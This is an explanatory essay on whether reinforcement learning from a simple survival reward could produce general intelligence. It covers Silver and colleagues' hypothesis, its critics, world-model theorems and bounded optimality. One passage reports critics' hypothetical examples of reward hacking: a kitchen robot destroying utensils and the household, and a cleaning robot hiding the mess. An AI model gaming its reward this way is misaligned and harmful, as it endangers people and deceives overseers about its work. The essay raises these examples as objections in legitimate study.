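# Learning from survival rewards as a route to general intelligence: the argument and the evidence

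## Background: reinforcement learning, survival rewards and general intelligence

Some AI researchers argue that an agent that learns by trial and error to obtain one simple reward, such as staying alive, would have to become generally intelligent if its world were rich enough and its time and resources were limited. The best-known version of this argument is in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which hypothesises that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward.

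The argument comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a machine or an animal can learn by trial and error which actions bring it more reward. The field uses some everyday words, such as "reward" and "goal", in narrower senses than usual.

### The learning loop

Reinforcement learning distinguishes between an agent, which chooses actions, and its environment, which is everything else, including the agent's own body if it has one. At each step, the agent receives an observation and a number, called the reward, from the environment and then chooses an action. The environment then changes and produces the next observation and reward.

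Take a forager, a simulated creature on a small island. Its energy level starts at 100, falls by one at every step and rises by five whenever it eats. At zero it dies. It can see the ground nearby and sense its own energy, and at each step it either moves one square or eats what lies underfoot. For every step on which it is still alive it receives a reward of 1. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, tested a learning agent in nearly this world: a grid of nine squares holding two kinds of object, only one of which was food, and the agent had to discover which. (In Yoshida's version the chance of surviving shrinks as the battery strays from a healthy level, so death can come before the charge reaches zero.)

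The forager's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it has observed. A policy can use the whole history of observations and actions, which helps when the forager can't see all of its world. For example, a forager that remembers where berries grew yesterday is likely to outlive one that reacts only to the square in front of it. A policy can also include chance, such as trying a random action one time in ten. Learning means changing the policy to get more reward.

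More reward over what period, though? The total that the agent learns to make large is the return, and most versions of it shrink distant rewards by a discount factor, a number below one written γ (gamma):

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the next reward, $r_2$ the one after it, and so on. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives a worked example. With γ at 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten steps ahead is worth about 0.42 now, and the same reward a hundred steps ahead is worth about 0.004. As a rule of thumb, such an agent looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is twenty in this example.

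The choice of γ matters a great deal for a survival reward. A forager that never eats lives for about 100 steps. With γ at 0.95, its return is about 19.9, compared with 20 for a forager that lives forever, so starving reduces the return of an agent at full energy by less than one per cent. With γ at 0.99, the two returns are about 63 and 100. The forager with the lower γ will still learn to eat when its energy runs low, because death is then close enough to reduce its return noticeably, but it has almost no reason to store food for the winter. Any ability that helps only after a long wait depends on a γ close to one.

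Whether exploring is worthwhile also depends on patience. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly settles for a reward of 0.9 per step and another that spends eighty steps experimenting, at an average of 0.2, before it finds a way to earn 1.0. After a hundred steps, the explorer has earned 36 in total and the other agent 90. The explorer catches up at step 640 and leads from then on.

Real agents also have limited memory and computing power, and the world keeps changing while they think. In Silver and colleagues' example, a lion attacks while an animal is still deciding whether to run. An agent with these limits is called a bounded agent.

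All of this assumes that a single number can stand for a goal. Legg and Hutter compare using a reward this way to training a dog. In a narrow sense the dog only wants treats, yet its owner can use them to teach it many tricks. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, had earlier proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of such a number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) works out the conditions under which it holds. The reward hypothesis concerns which goals a reward can express, whereas the similarly named reward-is-enough hypothesis concerns the abilities an agent would pick up while pursuing any one of them.

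### What "survival" can mean

The forager has a survival reward in the strict sense, since the agent receives it only for being alive. Yoshida starts with an equally simple reward, which is 1 while the agent is alive and 0 once it is dead. Researchers often reward the agent instead for things that survival depends on, such as energy or health, and these rewards are survival-like too. A reward for bringing internal variables closer to their healthy values is called homeostatic.

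Many games look like tests of survival but reward something else. The oldest example in this literature is the fungus-eater, a robot that the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda imagined on a distant planet, where it mines uranium and lives on wild fungi. Nakahara and Toda's *Optimal Strategies and Human Behavior in Fungus-Eater Game 4* (1964) analyses a formal version in which the robot's store of fungus drops by one unit with each move and play ends when the store is empty. The reward, however, is proportional to the uranium the robot has gathered. Toda and Miyamae (1967) write in *The Theory and an Experiment on a Simple Fungus-Eater Game* that "survival per se is no part of his single track goal".

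Their simplest case shows how much collecting ore and staying alive can differ as aims. A robot rewarded for collecting ore walks along a road that repeatedly forks into two paths and rejoins. On each stretch, there is a probability *p* that one path has a lump of ore and the other has a fungus, and the robot can take only one of them. Eating a fungus gives it enough energy for *a* more stretches. The robot therefore gives up one lump of ore by eating, which lets it collect an average of *p* × *a* lumps later. If that product is below one, the best policy is never to eat. For example, if a fungus provides energy for three stretches and the pair appears on one stretch in four, the product is 0.75. A robot that plays perfectly then takes every lump it meets and starves when its initial supply of energy runs out. On the same road, a forager rewarded for staying alive should eat every fungus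 it finds. Much of the time the two would behave alike, because the robot has to stay alive to collect ore. But when an agent learns to eat and hide in a game that awards points, its skill is evidence about learning from points, and only indirectly about learning from survival rewards.

Natural selection, by contrast, gives a hare no reward signal for escaping a fox. Hares whose inherited traits help them escape leave more young, so those traits become more common. Natural selection also produced the signals that animals learn from during their lives, such as the taste of food and the pain of a bite. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) contrasts artificial agents, whose reward functions engineers write, with animals, whose motivation originates in evolution over many generations. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come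 From?*, had already separated evaluation from learning mathematically. They use a fitness function to evaluate an agent's whole life and a reward function for the agent to learn from, and the best reward function is the one that produces the fittest learners.

Simulations can keep evolution and learning separate or merge them. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024), agents inherit a reward function from their parents, with mutations, and spend their lives learning to maximise it. They die of hunger or old age, and nobody ranks them or selects the best. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) instead turns fitness into rewards that agents receive directly, one for longevity and one for the amount of shared genetic material in the environment. Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as one possible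 reward signal among many. This is reasonable at a high level of abstraction, but it obscures what is improving, because selection works on a population across generations, while the argument about survival rewards concerns a single agent that learns within one life.

### Defining general intelligence

For Silver and colleagues, an agent is generally intelligent if it is flexible enough to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of situation. People, for instance, cross water by swimming or building a boat, and communicate by speech, writing or sign, depending on the circumstances. The definition is loose, but it captures what most people mean by the term.

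Legg and Hutter wanted something exact. They collected definitions from psychologists, found that most of them involved succeeding at goals in situations that one cannot wholly foresee, and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

The left-hand side, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the intelligence of the agent $\pi$. On the right, $\mu$ (mu) stands for one environment, with its own rule for giving rewards, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The sign $\sum$ means to add up the results for every environment in the set.

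The remaining term is the weight, $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes twenty bits has a weight of about one millionth. Legg and Hutter justify favoring simpler environments by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. The formula has no discount factor because any fixed horizon would be too short for some tasks. Legg and Hutter capped the total reward instead, so the forager's reward of 1 per step would have to shrink over time to fit under the cap.

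Their example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov. Its expected reward is very high in the chess environment, but chess takes many bits to describe and therefore carries little weight, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in any other environment. By this measure it ranks below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations. The forager's island is likewise only one term in an infinite sum. However well the forager does there, it can score highly only if what it learned also works in worlds it has never seen.

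The definitions differ on this point. Silver and colleagues expect the variety to come from within one sufficiently complex world, where an animal must forage, fight and flee to serve a single reward. An agent could achieve all of those subgoals, and so count as flexible, but still score poorly on Legg and Hutter's sum if its skills depended on regularities specific to that world.

Nobody can compute the score, because no program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. To get round this, *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposes favouring environments that a computer can run quickly over those with the shortest description. AIXI, the mathematically defined agent with the highest possible score, cannot be computed either. Legg and Hutter say they do not know how well a human would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses. The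 formula is best taken as a precise definition of "general", and practical tests can only sample the environments it covers.

### New instances and new tasks

Generalisation means doing well on cases not met in training. These cases may be new instances of a familiar task or entirely new tasks, and the two differ greatly in difficulty. If the forager is moved to a second island, with the same berries in other places, it faces a new instance of the task it already knows. If it is rewarded for the height of a pile of stones, it faces a new task. Any improvement in how well it stacks stones, or how quickly it learns to, that results from its time on the island is called transfer.

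It can be hard to tell whether a case is a new instance. Silver and colleagues describe a fruit-eating animal that meets a new tree every day and may also be injured, suffer a drought or face an invasive species. A drought can require behaviour that the animal has never needed before, but it doesn't change what counts as success. A workable rule is to treat a case as a new instance if the reward is still given for the same thing, however strange the circumstances.

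Success on new instances of a task is a poor guide to whether an agent can transfer what it learned to other tasks, and even small changes to a task can make a trained agent fail. Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, cite a 2017 experiment by Kansky and colleagues in which a model trained on one video game performed at chance level on different tasks within that game. The result is old and concerns a model trained on a single game, so it does not establish a limit on what later systems can do. Juliani and colleagues prefer a definition by the AI researcher François Chollet, under which the more intelligent of two agents is the one that reaches a given level on a new task with less experience, less prior knowledge and fewer built-in advantages. Under this definition, the question about the forager is how much less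 practice it needs to learn stone-stacking because of its time on the island, rather than whether it can stack stones at all.

### Where the idea came from

Turing (1950) suggested writing a simple program to imitate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing a more complex one to imitate an adult's. The education would include rewards and punishments. This "child machine" would become more likely to repeat actions that had led to a reward, and less likely to repeat those that came shortly before a punishment signal. Turing had built one and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching methods were too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. He also compared the project with evolution: the machine's structure corresponds to heredity, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement replaces natural selection. He hoped this process would be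 faster than evolution.

Turing wrote that rewards and punishments could "at best be a part of the teaching process", because if a pupil has no other channel to its teacher, the number of rewards and punishments limits how much information it can receive. He wanted a second, "unemotional" channel for instructions in some symbolic language. Silver and colleagues answer a similar worry by pointing out that an agent can also learn from its observations, for instance by predicting what it will see next.

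Toda came to the subject from psychology. According to *Embodied Cognitive Science*, a chapter of Pfeifer and Scheier's textbook, he proposed the fungus-eater in 1961 as an alternative to laboratory studies of memory, perception or learning in isolation. His first paper on the game dates from 1962. A creature alone on a distant planet has to see, navigate, handle objects and decide what to do next, and Toda expected to learn more about intelligence from how these abilities fit together than from any one of them. Yoshida recounts that W. Grey Walter had already built small robots that wandered around a room and recharged their own batteries.

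Toda used the robot to study how people plan. He and his colleagues worked out the best possible play and then had students play the same games. In one experiment, most students followed a clear rule for when to stop and eat, but the rule did not depend on how common fungus and uranium were. Toda and Miyamae suspected that their huge, colourful display had distracted the players. The group planned to start with a very simple robot in a very simple world and gradually make both more complex until they came close to a human and a human's surroundings. In the four games the group had solved by 1967, the robot was still choosing between two paths.

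## The argument that one simple goal calls for every ability

Perception, memory, planning, language and social skill look so different that researchers have usually given each its own goal, such as labelling objects correctly or parsing sentences. Silver and colleagues propose that the pursuit of a single reward could account for all of them. Their argument has four steps:

1. In a world as complex as the natural one, even a simple reward is hard to get.
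2. Getting a lot of it takes perception, memory, planning, social skill and language.
3. An agent that maximises the reward must therefore show these abilities.
4. A powerful enough learner in such a world will come to behave like that agent.

The main example is a squirrel whose reward is satiation, the opposite of hunger. To stay well fed, it has to tell good nuts from bad, handle them on branches and in soil, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other animals about where the nuts are. Another example is an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. A simple agent would learn to recognise pebbles and pick them up. A better one would find pebble beaches and learn how tides move the stones. The best might persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, invent machines for the job or set up a company to collect them.

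Silver and colleagues conclude from such cases that the choice of reward may matter little. A squirrel that maximised its survival time, or minimised its pain, would need much the same skills as one that minimised its hunger. They argue that if an artificial agent's experience is rich enough, "singular goals (such as battery-life or survival)" may likewise require a wide variety of subgoals, and that maximising the reward should then be enough to produce artificial general intelligence.

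Proponents see two advantages in a single reward over giving each ability its own goal. A single reward explains why an animal has a given ability. For example, an animal that can tell crocodiles from logs is less likely to be eaten. It also explains how the abilities fit together, whereas engineers who build a vision system, a planner and a language system separately find it hard to combine them.

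### The hypothesis and the conjecture

The first three steps make up the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which concerns the behaviour that earns a high return, not how an agent acquires it. The hypothesis would be equally true if a programmer wrote that behaviour by hand or evolution produced it. The last step is a separate conjecture about learning. Sutton made the same distinction in an interview with the psychologist Stephen Hanson for AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021): "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution."

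The best possible policy can be very hard to learn. Suppose the forager's island had a locked food store that opened with a ten-digit code. The best possible policy would enter the right code on the first day, but a learner with no clue to the code would need about five billion attempts on average to find it.

Silver and colleagues reason that if an agent can keep adjusting its behaviour to improve its return, it must eventually develop any ability that its environment repeatedly demands. They offer no theoretical guarantee about how much experience this would take, and expect the pace to depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and the assumptions built into the learner. They accept that one could construct environments in which learning fails, but conjecture that powerful learners in complex environments will develop sophisticated intelligence in practice.

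### How much the environment contributes

Roitblat, a critic of the hypothesis, objects in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that reward alone explains very little, because the environment determines what an agent has to do to get it. The examples support his objection. The same reward for staying alive requires little more than recognising food in Yoshida's tiny grid but far more on a savannah, so the difference must come from the environment. Likewise, the pebble collector has a use for language only if there are people to persuade.

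Silver and colleagues would not dispute this, since their argument starts from a complex environment. They grant that an agent's teachers, tools, friends and enemies will shape its abilities, but argue that some form of intelligence will emerge whatever the details, just as children become capable adults in any culture. The comparison with children is little evidence about an agent that starts from nothing on an empty island, because children everywhere start with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and every culture surrounds them with language and other people.

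Course slides from McGill University on the hypothesis of Silver and colleagues give the natural world as a definite example of a rich enough world and "some similarly rich simulated worlds" as a possible one. According to the slides, most environments that reinforcement learning researchers use are not rich enough.

A rich environment may not be enough either, because it can still contain simple ways to get reward. Silver and colleagues also give the example of a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, which they say would have to recognise dirty utensils, predict messes from conversation and encourage children to be tidier. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that the robot could keep the kitchen clean for good by destroying the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. He concludes that a human designer has to impose constraints, and that the intelligence in those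 constraints does not come from the reward. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) cites a milder case, in which a cleaning robot hides the mess.

This is a serious objection to using such a robot, but the hypothesis is about abilities, not good conduct, and a robot that could eliminate a household would need considerable skill in perception and planning. The example is a stronger objection to the claim that the robot "must" have the particular abilities on Silver and colleagues' list, because once there are no children, the robot has no need to understand them. Maximising a reward requires only the abilities that the best available strategy uses, and nobody has shown that this strategy always uses every ability on the list.

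Organisms can succeed with simple strategies. Glukhov points out that plants are the most successful organisms on Earth by biomass, followed by bacteria. An oak survives in the same woods as a squirrel without planning or social skill. Silver and colleagues could answer that a squirrel cannot live like an oak, and that the two face different problems because the body counts as part of the environment. This answer is consistent, but it makes the conclusion depend even more on the environment, which now has to include a body that takes intelligence to control.

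Glukhov also discusses web-building spiders, which see poorly but are very sensitive to vibration. Better eyesight might help them catch more prey, but it would take resources to maintain. Glukhov argues that such trade-offs rule out a single reward because the benefits and drawbacks have no common unit. A survival reward does provide one, since both affect how long the spider can expect to live. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) takes up the wider dispute over whether one number can represent every goal. The spider better supports a different worry, which is that if abilities take resources to maintain, maximising a reward favours dropping any whose benefit in the agent's own world doesn't justify those resources, including some that would be useful elsewhere.

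### Circularity and vagueness

Roitblat also argues that the hypothesis is circular. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as an ability to achieve goals, measure success at goals by reward, and then explain intelligence as the result of maximising reward. He compares them to the character in Molière who says that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

Sutton came close to accepting part of this charge when he told Hanson that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". If being intelligent just means being good at getting whatever reward one has, it is trivially true that maximising reward is enough for intelligence. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) treats reward maximisation as one of several competing definitions.

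But the charge fails when intelligence means general intelligence. An agent can be excellent at one goal and useless at others, as Deep Blue was outside chess. So the claim that pursuing one goal in a rich world would produce the ability to achieve many could be false. Silver and colleagues also anticipate the related objection that one can produce any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, for example by rewarding an agent for each grammatical sentence. They claim that abilities such as language will arise under rewards that have nothing to do with language.

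Vagueness is a more serious problem. Roitblat calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". It requires a "rich" environment and a "powerful" agent, and it predicts "most if not all" of the abilities associated with intelligence. If an agent fails to become intelligent, a defender can always say that its world was too poor or its learning algorithm too weak. Silver and colleagues also argue only informally that a rich world requires each ability, by describing situations in which it would be useful. The McGill slides fairly call this a thought experiment. Testing the hypothesis would require specifying the world, the learner and the expected abilities in advance.

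Roitblat also argues that explanations of this kind repeat a mistake that the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised in their colleagues, who assumed that every feature of an organism is there because it solved a problem. Gould and Lewontin compared some features to spandrels, the roughly triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice, which look designed for their decoration but exist only because the arches do. An ability might similarly be a side effect of others, with no reward of its own. This is an objection to the strongest version of the hypothesis, that all intelligence serves to maximise reward. Reward might still produce general intelligence, since useful abilities could arise as side effects too.

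In a short note on Roitblat's essay, Stephen Downes wrote that he had seen many arguments that neural networks could not possibly do something, and that the networks had always ended up doing it. His observation is a good reason to distrust claims of impossibility based on concepts alone, but it doesn't show that simple rewards were responsible for those successes. Silver and colleagues themselves attribute much of the recent progress in perception to training on labelled examples, and much of the progress in language to predicting text.

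### Glukhov's case against reducing intelligence to reward

Glukhov argues more broadly that the hypothesis repeats two earlier mistakes. One is *Homo economicus*, the economists' model of a person who always pursues the greatest gain. He says that a typical innovator can expect little or no reward, because the rest of society gets most of the benefit, and that many criminals would earn more over their lives from honest work. Yet people still innovate and commit crimes.

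Defenders of the theory can reply that reward in reinforcement learning can include curiosity, pride or anything else that an agent's internal signal responds to, not just money, and that an agent that is still learning may misjudge which actions will be rewarded. But if they infer the reward from the behaviour afterwards, every behaviour counts as maximising something. Glukhov anticipates this defence when he doubts that "calling" and "personal fulfillment" can rescue the theory. Defenders of the survival argument can't respond this way, because their argument fixes the reward in advance. Anything people do that doesn't help them stay alive, such as writing novels, must then come from some other reward or be a side effect of abilities that do help.

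Glukhov thinks the other mistake is behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by an animal's history of stimuli, rewards and punishments. Silver and colleagues say their position differs because a reinforcement learning agent can build and use internal states. Glukhov responds that even the most radical behaviourists accepted internal states but considered them secondary. Sutton replied to Hanson that behaviourists had refused to talk about what goes on inside the mind, whereas he and his colleagues study the algorithms inside it. That is true of the field's research, but the hypothesis itself is stated only in terms of an agent, an environment and a reward. It therefore resembles behaviourism, though that doesn't show it is wrong.

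Glukhov distinguishes optimisation from invention. Nerve cells with overlapping sensitivities send the brain the same signal over several channels, which protects the signal against noise. Evolution could develop this arrangement gradually, adding channels until another one would do more harm than good. Engineers use a cleverer method called block coding, which adds a short summary to each block of data so that the receiver can correct errors. Glukhov holds that no series of small improvements leads from repetition to block codes, and that no agent trained on a single reward, however complex, could discover them.

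This matters for the pebble collector, which is supposed to invent new technologies, but Glukhov asserts the impossibility without proving it. Instead of reaching an invention through a series of small changes in its behaviour, an agent could work out the idea internally if it had learned to predict the results of actions it had never tried. Sutton told Hanson that reward should drive an agent to build this kind of predictive model. So the disagreement is about whether a learner would develop one.

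### Whether a learner would find the abilities

Roitblat objects that reward can only select among actions that are already available, not create new ones. He gives the example of a mouse in a cave, which does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. He is right that the mouse can't grow wings, but most abilities are new combinations of old actions. The forager has only five actions (moving in four directions and eating), yet these make about 95 trillion different sequences of twenty steps. Speech is likewise a long series of small movements.

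The same arithmetic shows why learning is difficult. If the agent received a reward only at the end of a successful sequence, it could not find a good sequence by trying them all. Silver and colleagues answer that learners don't rely on the reward alone. Many learn a value function, a prediction of the reward still to come, which they can use to judge whether their prospects are improving long before any reward arrives. A forager that has often found berries near water could then learn to expect them when it hears a stream. Such predictions greatly reduce the experience needed in many problems, but they don't provide the missing guarantee.

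*Reward Is Not Enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that one reward signal can't feasibly train every ability. In its example, a young bird receives more reward the better its song sounds. The bird also uses this reward to decide how to divide its time between practising and looking for food, and a signal that is good for improving the song can be bad for making that decision. A survival reward avoids this conflict in principle, because both singing and foraging count towards it according to their effect on the bird's life, but it gives the bird almost no information about which note was wrong.

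Learners also need something to start from. Roitblat notes that AlphaZero, the game-playing program that Silver and colleagues cite as a success, received the rules of its games and a search procedure from its designers. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports the reward-is-enough hypothesis, but holds that a humanlike agent needs a minimal set of components, which designers must build in or the agent must acquire. Silver and colleagues accept that some knowledge has to be innate, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions. They say such knowledge comes from evolution in animals and from design in machines, so their conjecture allows learners to start with some knowledge.

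An agent can't learn from its own death, a problem specific to survival that the gazelle illustrates. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study this problem for agents that live only once. They consider an agent guaranteed to end up acting as well as possible in any environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never stop exploring, since a better option might always be hidden behind something it has not tried enough. They prove that, unless its world offers a way to get nearly the maximum reward forever, the agent is certain either to destroy itself or to end up unable to do so.

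This result doesn't refute Silver and colleagues' conjecture, because they don't claim that their learner would succeed in every possible environment. But the theorem does rule out one version of the argument, in which a sufficiently curious agent, alone in a dangerous world, is sure to work everything out. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that lets a mentor explore for it. In a simulation, the experimenter can instead restart the agent after each death and let it learn over thousands of lives.

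### What Richens and colleagues proved about world models

So far, the claim that success requires understanding has rested on examples. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove one version of it mathematically. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for anything from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximation of the probability that a given action in a given state will lead to each possible next state.

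Their agent receives a goal as an input, along with the history of what has happened so far, and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the stream and then the berry patch, or a choice between sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times that of the best possible agent. With δ (delta) at 0.1, for example, it succeeds at least 90 per cent as often. They then show that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can recover each probability $P$ with an error of at most

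$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an event has a probability of one half and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for an agent that handles goals of depth 50, and at most about 0.03 for one that handles goals of depth 500.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that shaking a certain tree brings down fruit 30 per cent of the time, and that we want to find this number by watching the agent choose. We give it the goal of moving left or right and then shaking the tree twenty times. If it moves left, fruit must fall at most *k* times, and if it moves right, more than *k* times. When *k* is 5, a perfect agent goes right, because more than five falls is the likelier outcome. When *k* is 6, it goes left. We can infer from this switch that the agent's choices reflect a probability of about 6 in 20. We can reconstruct the whole model from the agent's behaviour alone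 by repeating this for every state and action.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions, but the recovered model was still fairly accurate. Its average error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result supports the idea that broad competence requires knowledge of how the world works. It also suggests how an agent could go from a few goals to many, since the proof uses only a small set of simple goals, and an agent with an accurate model has the information to pursue any other well-defined goal in the same environment. However, the theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains this information, and the agent may not use it to plan. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal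 only for goals one step ahead need not have a world model.

The main difficulty for the argument about survival is the direction of the proof. Richens and colleagues start with an agent that can already achieve many different goals and deduce that it has a world model, whereas Silver and colleagues need to deduce that an agent trained on one reward can achieve many goals. The forager takes no goals as input, so nobody can offer it bets about the tree. It has one policy for one purpose, and Richens and colleagues note that fully determining how an environment works requires the best policies for several goals.

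An agent with one purpose can do well with a very incomplete model. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) worked out how accurate a model has to be for an agent that uses it to predict future reward. (Two of the colleagues, Singh and Silver, later co-wrote *Reward is enough*.) Two models are equally good for this purpose if they give the same results for the policies and value functions that the agent will consider, even if they disagree about everything else. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, a full model contains 1,900 independent numbers. Giving the right results for one policy and one value function places at most 20 constraints on those numbers, one for each state. An agent searching for the best policy has to consider more than one, and fewer models remain acceptable as the set of policies and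 value functions grows, until, with enough of them, only the true model is left.

So an agent needs a complete model when it has a wide range of purposes, and a single reward may not give it that range. The forager has to predict where food will be, but it can ignore how stones balance on each other unless that affects its food or safety. Someone who shares Silver and colleagues' view could reply that survival in a rich world involves a wide range of subgoals. If an agent could stay alive only by reliably achieving many long and varied subgoals, something like the theorem might apply to the parts of the world those subgoals involve. This is probably the best way to connect the two arguments, but Richens and colleagues do not prove that any survival reward has this effect.

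They briefly mention survival. An animal that had to succeed at such tasks on its first attempt, perhaps because failure could kill it, would need to be competent in the sense of the theorem and would therefore have a world model. But their proof does not cover a world where the agent can die, because it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the other restrictions. His version allows agents that act partly at random and agents that can't see the whole state of their world, provided that δ is below one half. He warns that the result might no longer hold if the agent also had to achieve its goals quickly, as the forager must to avoid starving, because his proof allows the agent to wander at random without a time limit.

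## Why limited time, memory and computation are said to favour general abilities

An agent with unlimited memory and computing power could stay alive without understanding anything general about its world, by storing the best action for every situation it might meet and looking it up each time. No real agent can do this. The second half of the case for survival rewards is that an agent much smaller than its world has to rely on knowledge that applies to many situations, and that this pushes it towards general abilities.

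### Rules that replace a table

Suppose the plants on the forager's island differ in 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the berries are red or whether the plant grows near water. These features make 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 kinds of plant, and the forager has to know which are safe to eat. If it has 1,000 memory slots and stores one kind in each, it covers less than 0.1 per cent of them. But if safety depends on only three of the features, a rule with eight entries, one for each combination of those three, gives the right answer for every plant, including those the forager has never seen.

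The rule also reduces the experience a forager needs. A forager that meets plants at random will see all eight combinations after about 22 plants on average, but would need about 15 million to see every kind. The figure of 22 assumes that the forager already knows which three features matter. There are 1,140 ways to choose three features out of 20, so finding the right ones takes more plants, but still far fewer than 15 million.

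A small memory makes the forager depend on regularities in the world, and rules help only if those regularities exist. If a separate coin toss had settled whether each kind of plant was safe, the forager could learn nothing about one kind from another. It could do no better than memorise 1,000 kinds and guess the rest, which would make it right about 50.05 per cent of the time. Memorising can also be good enough if the same plants keep turning up. If 1,000 common kinds made up 95 per cent of the plants that the forager met, memorising those and guessing the rest would make it right 97.5 per cent of the time.

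*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) illustrates the same trade-off with the Rubik's cube. Researchers used a great deal of computation to find the shortest solution from every position. None takes more than 20 moves, but the solutions have little structure and fill a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, but their whole method fits in a short booklet. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences and work through subgoals, such as completing one side.

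However, a method that works for every position of the cube is useful only for cubes. Similarly, the forager's rule covers a million kinds of plant but ignores 17 of their features. If the forager later had to gather plants that burn well, it might need the features it had ignored to save memory. Limited memory can explain why an agent generalises to new instances of its own task, but the agent can transfer what it has learned to a new task only if the two tasks share some structure.

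### The best program for a given machine

Thinking takes time as well as memory. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian set out to define the best behaviour for an agent whose thinking time counts against it. Earlier theories had described a perfectly rational agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected value given what it has observed, but the situation may change while the agent is working out that action. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on the clock.

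Russell and Subramanian therefore look for the best program instead of the best action:

$$p^{*} = \underset{p \,\in\, P_M}{\arg\max}\; V(p)$$

Here $M$ is the machine and $P_M$ is the set of all programs it can run. $V(p)$ is the expected value of what happens when the machine runs program $p$ in the environments it may face, and arg max gives the program $p^{*}$ with the highest value. An agent that runs this program is bounded-optimal. The world keeps changing while the machine runs its program step by step, so a slow program's value is reduced by whatever the agent loses while it waits. A computer with eight megabytes of memory has $2^{2^{26}}$ possible programs. At least one of them must have the best expected results in tournament chess, although nobody knows which.

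This definition doesn't require planning, learning or general rules. The best program may be very crude, and in a dangerous world it often will be. Suppose the forager has to choose a hiding place while a predator hunts nearby, with a 5 per cent risk of dying on each step until it has chosen. Careful deliberation takes five steps and finds a good place 95 per cent of the time. The forager survives the five steps with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77.4 per cent, so deliberation succeeds about 73.5 per cent of the time. A reflex chooses badly four times as often, finding a good place only 80 per cent of the time, but it takes just one step, so it succeeds 0.95 × 0.80 = 76 per cent of the time.

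Small changes reverse the result. Deliberation does better than the reflex if the risk per step is below about 4.2 per cent. At 1 per cent, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the reflex. It also does better at the original risk if the forager thinks slightly faster and finishes in four steps. A limit on thinking speed therefore favours deliberation in safe surroundings and reflexes in dangerous ones.

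Russell and Subramanian prove results of this kind for a machine that sorts mail and has to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives. It can use several decision procedures, each with its own running time and quality, where quality is the expected reward from following the procedure's answer. If the machine knows its deadline, it should run the single highest-quality procedure that will finish in time. If each second of delay reduces the reward by the same amount, it should run the procedure whose quality is highest after subtracting the reward lost while it runs.

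When the deadline is uncertain, a faster but less accurate procedure can be the better choice. In one of their examples, three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take two, five and seven seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. The most accurate procedure averages only 0.21, because the deadline comes before it finishes 70 per cent of the time. The five-second procedure averages 0.25, and no combination of the three does better.

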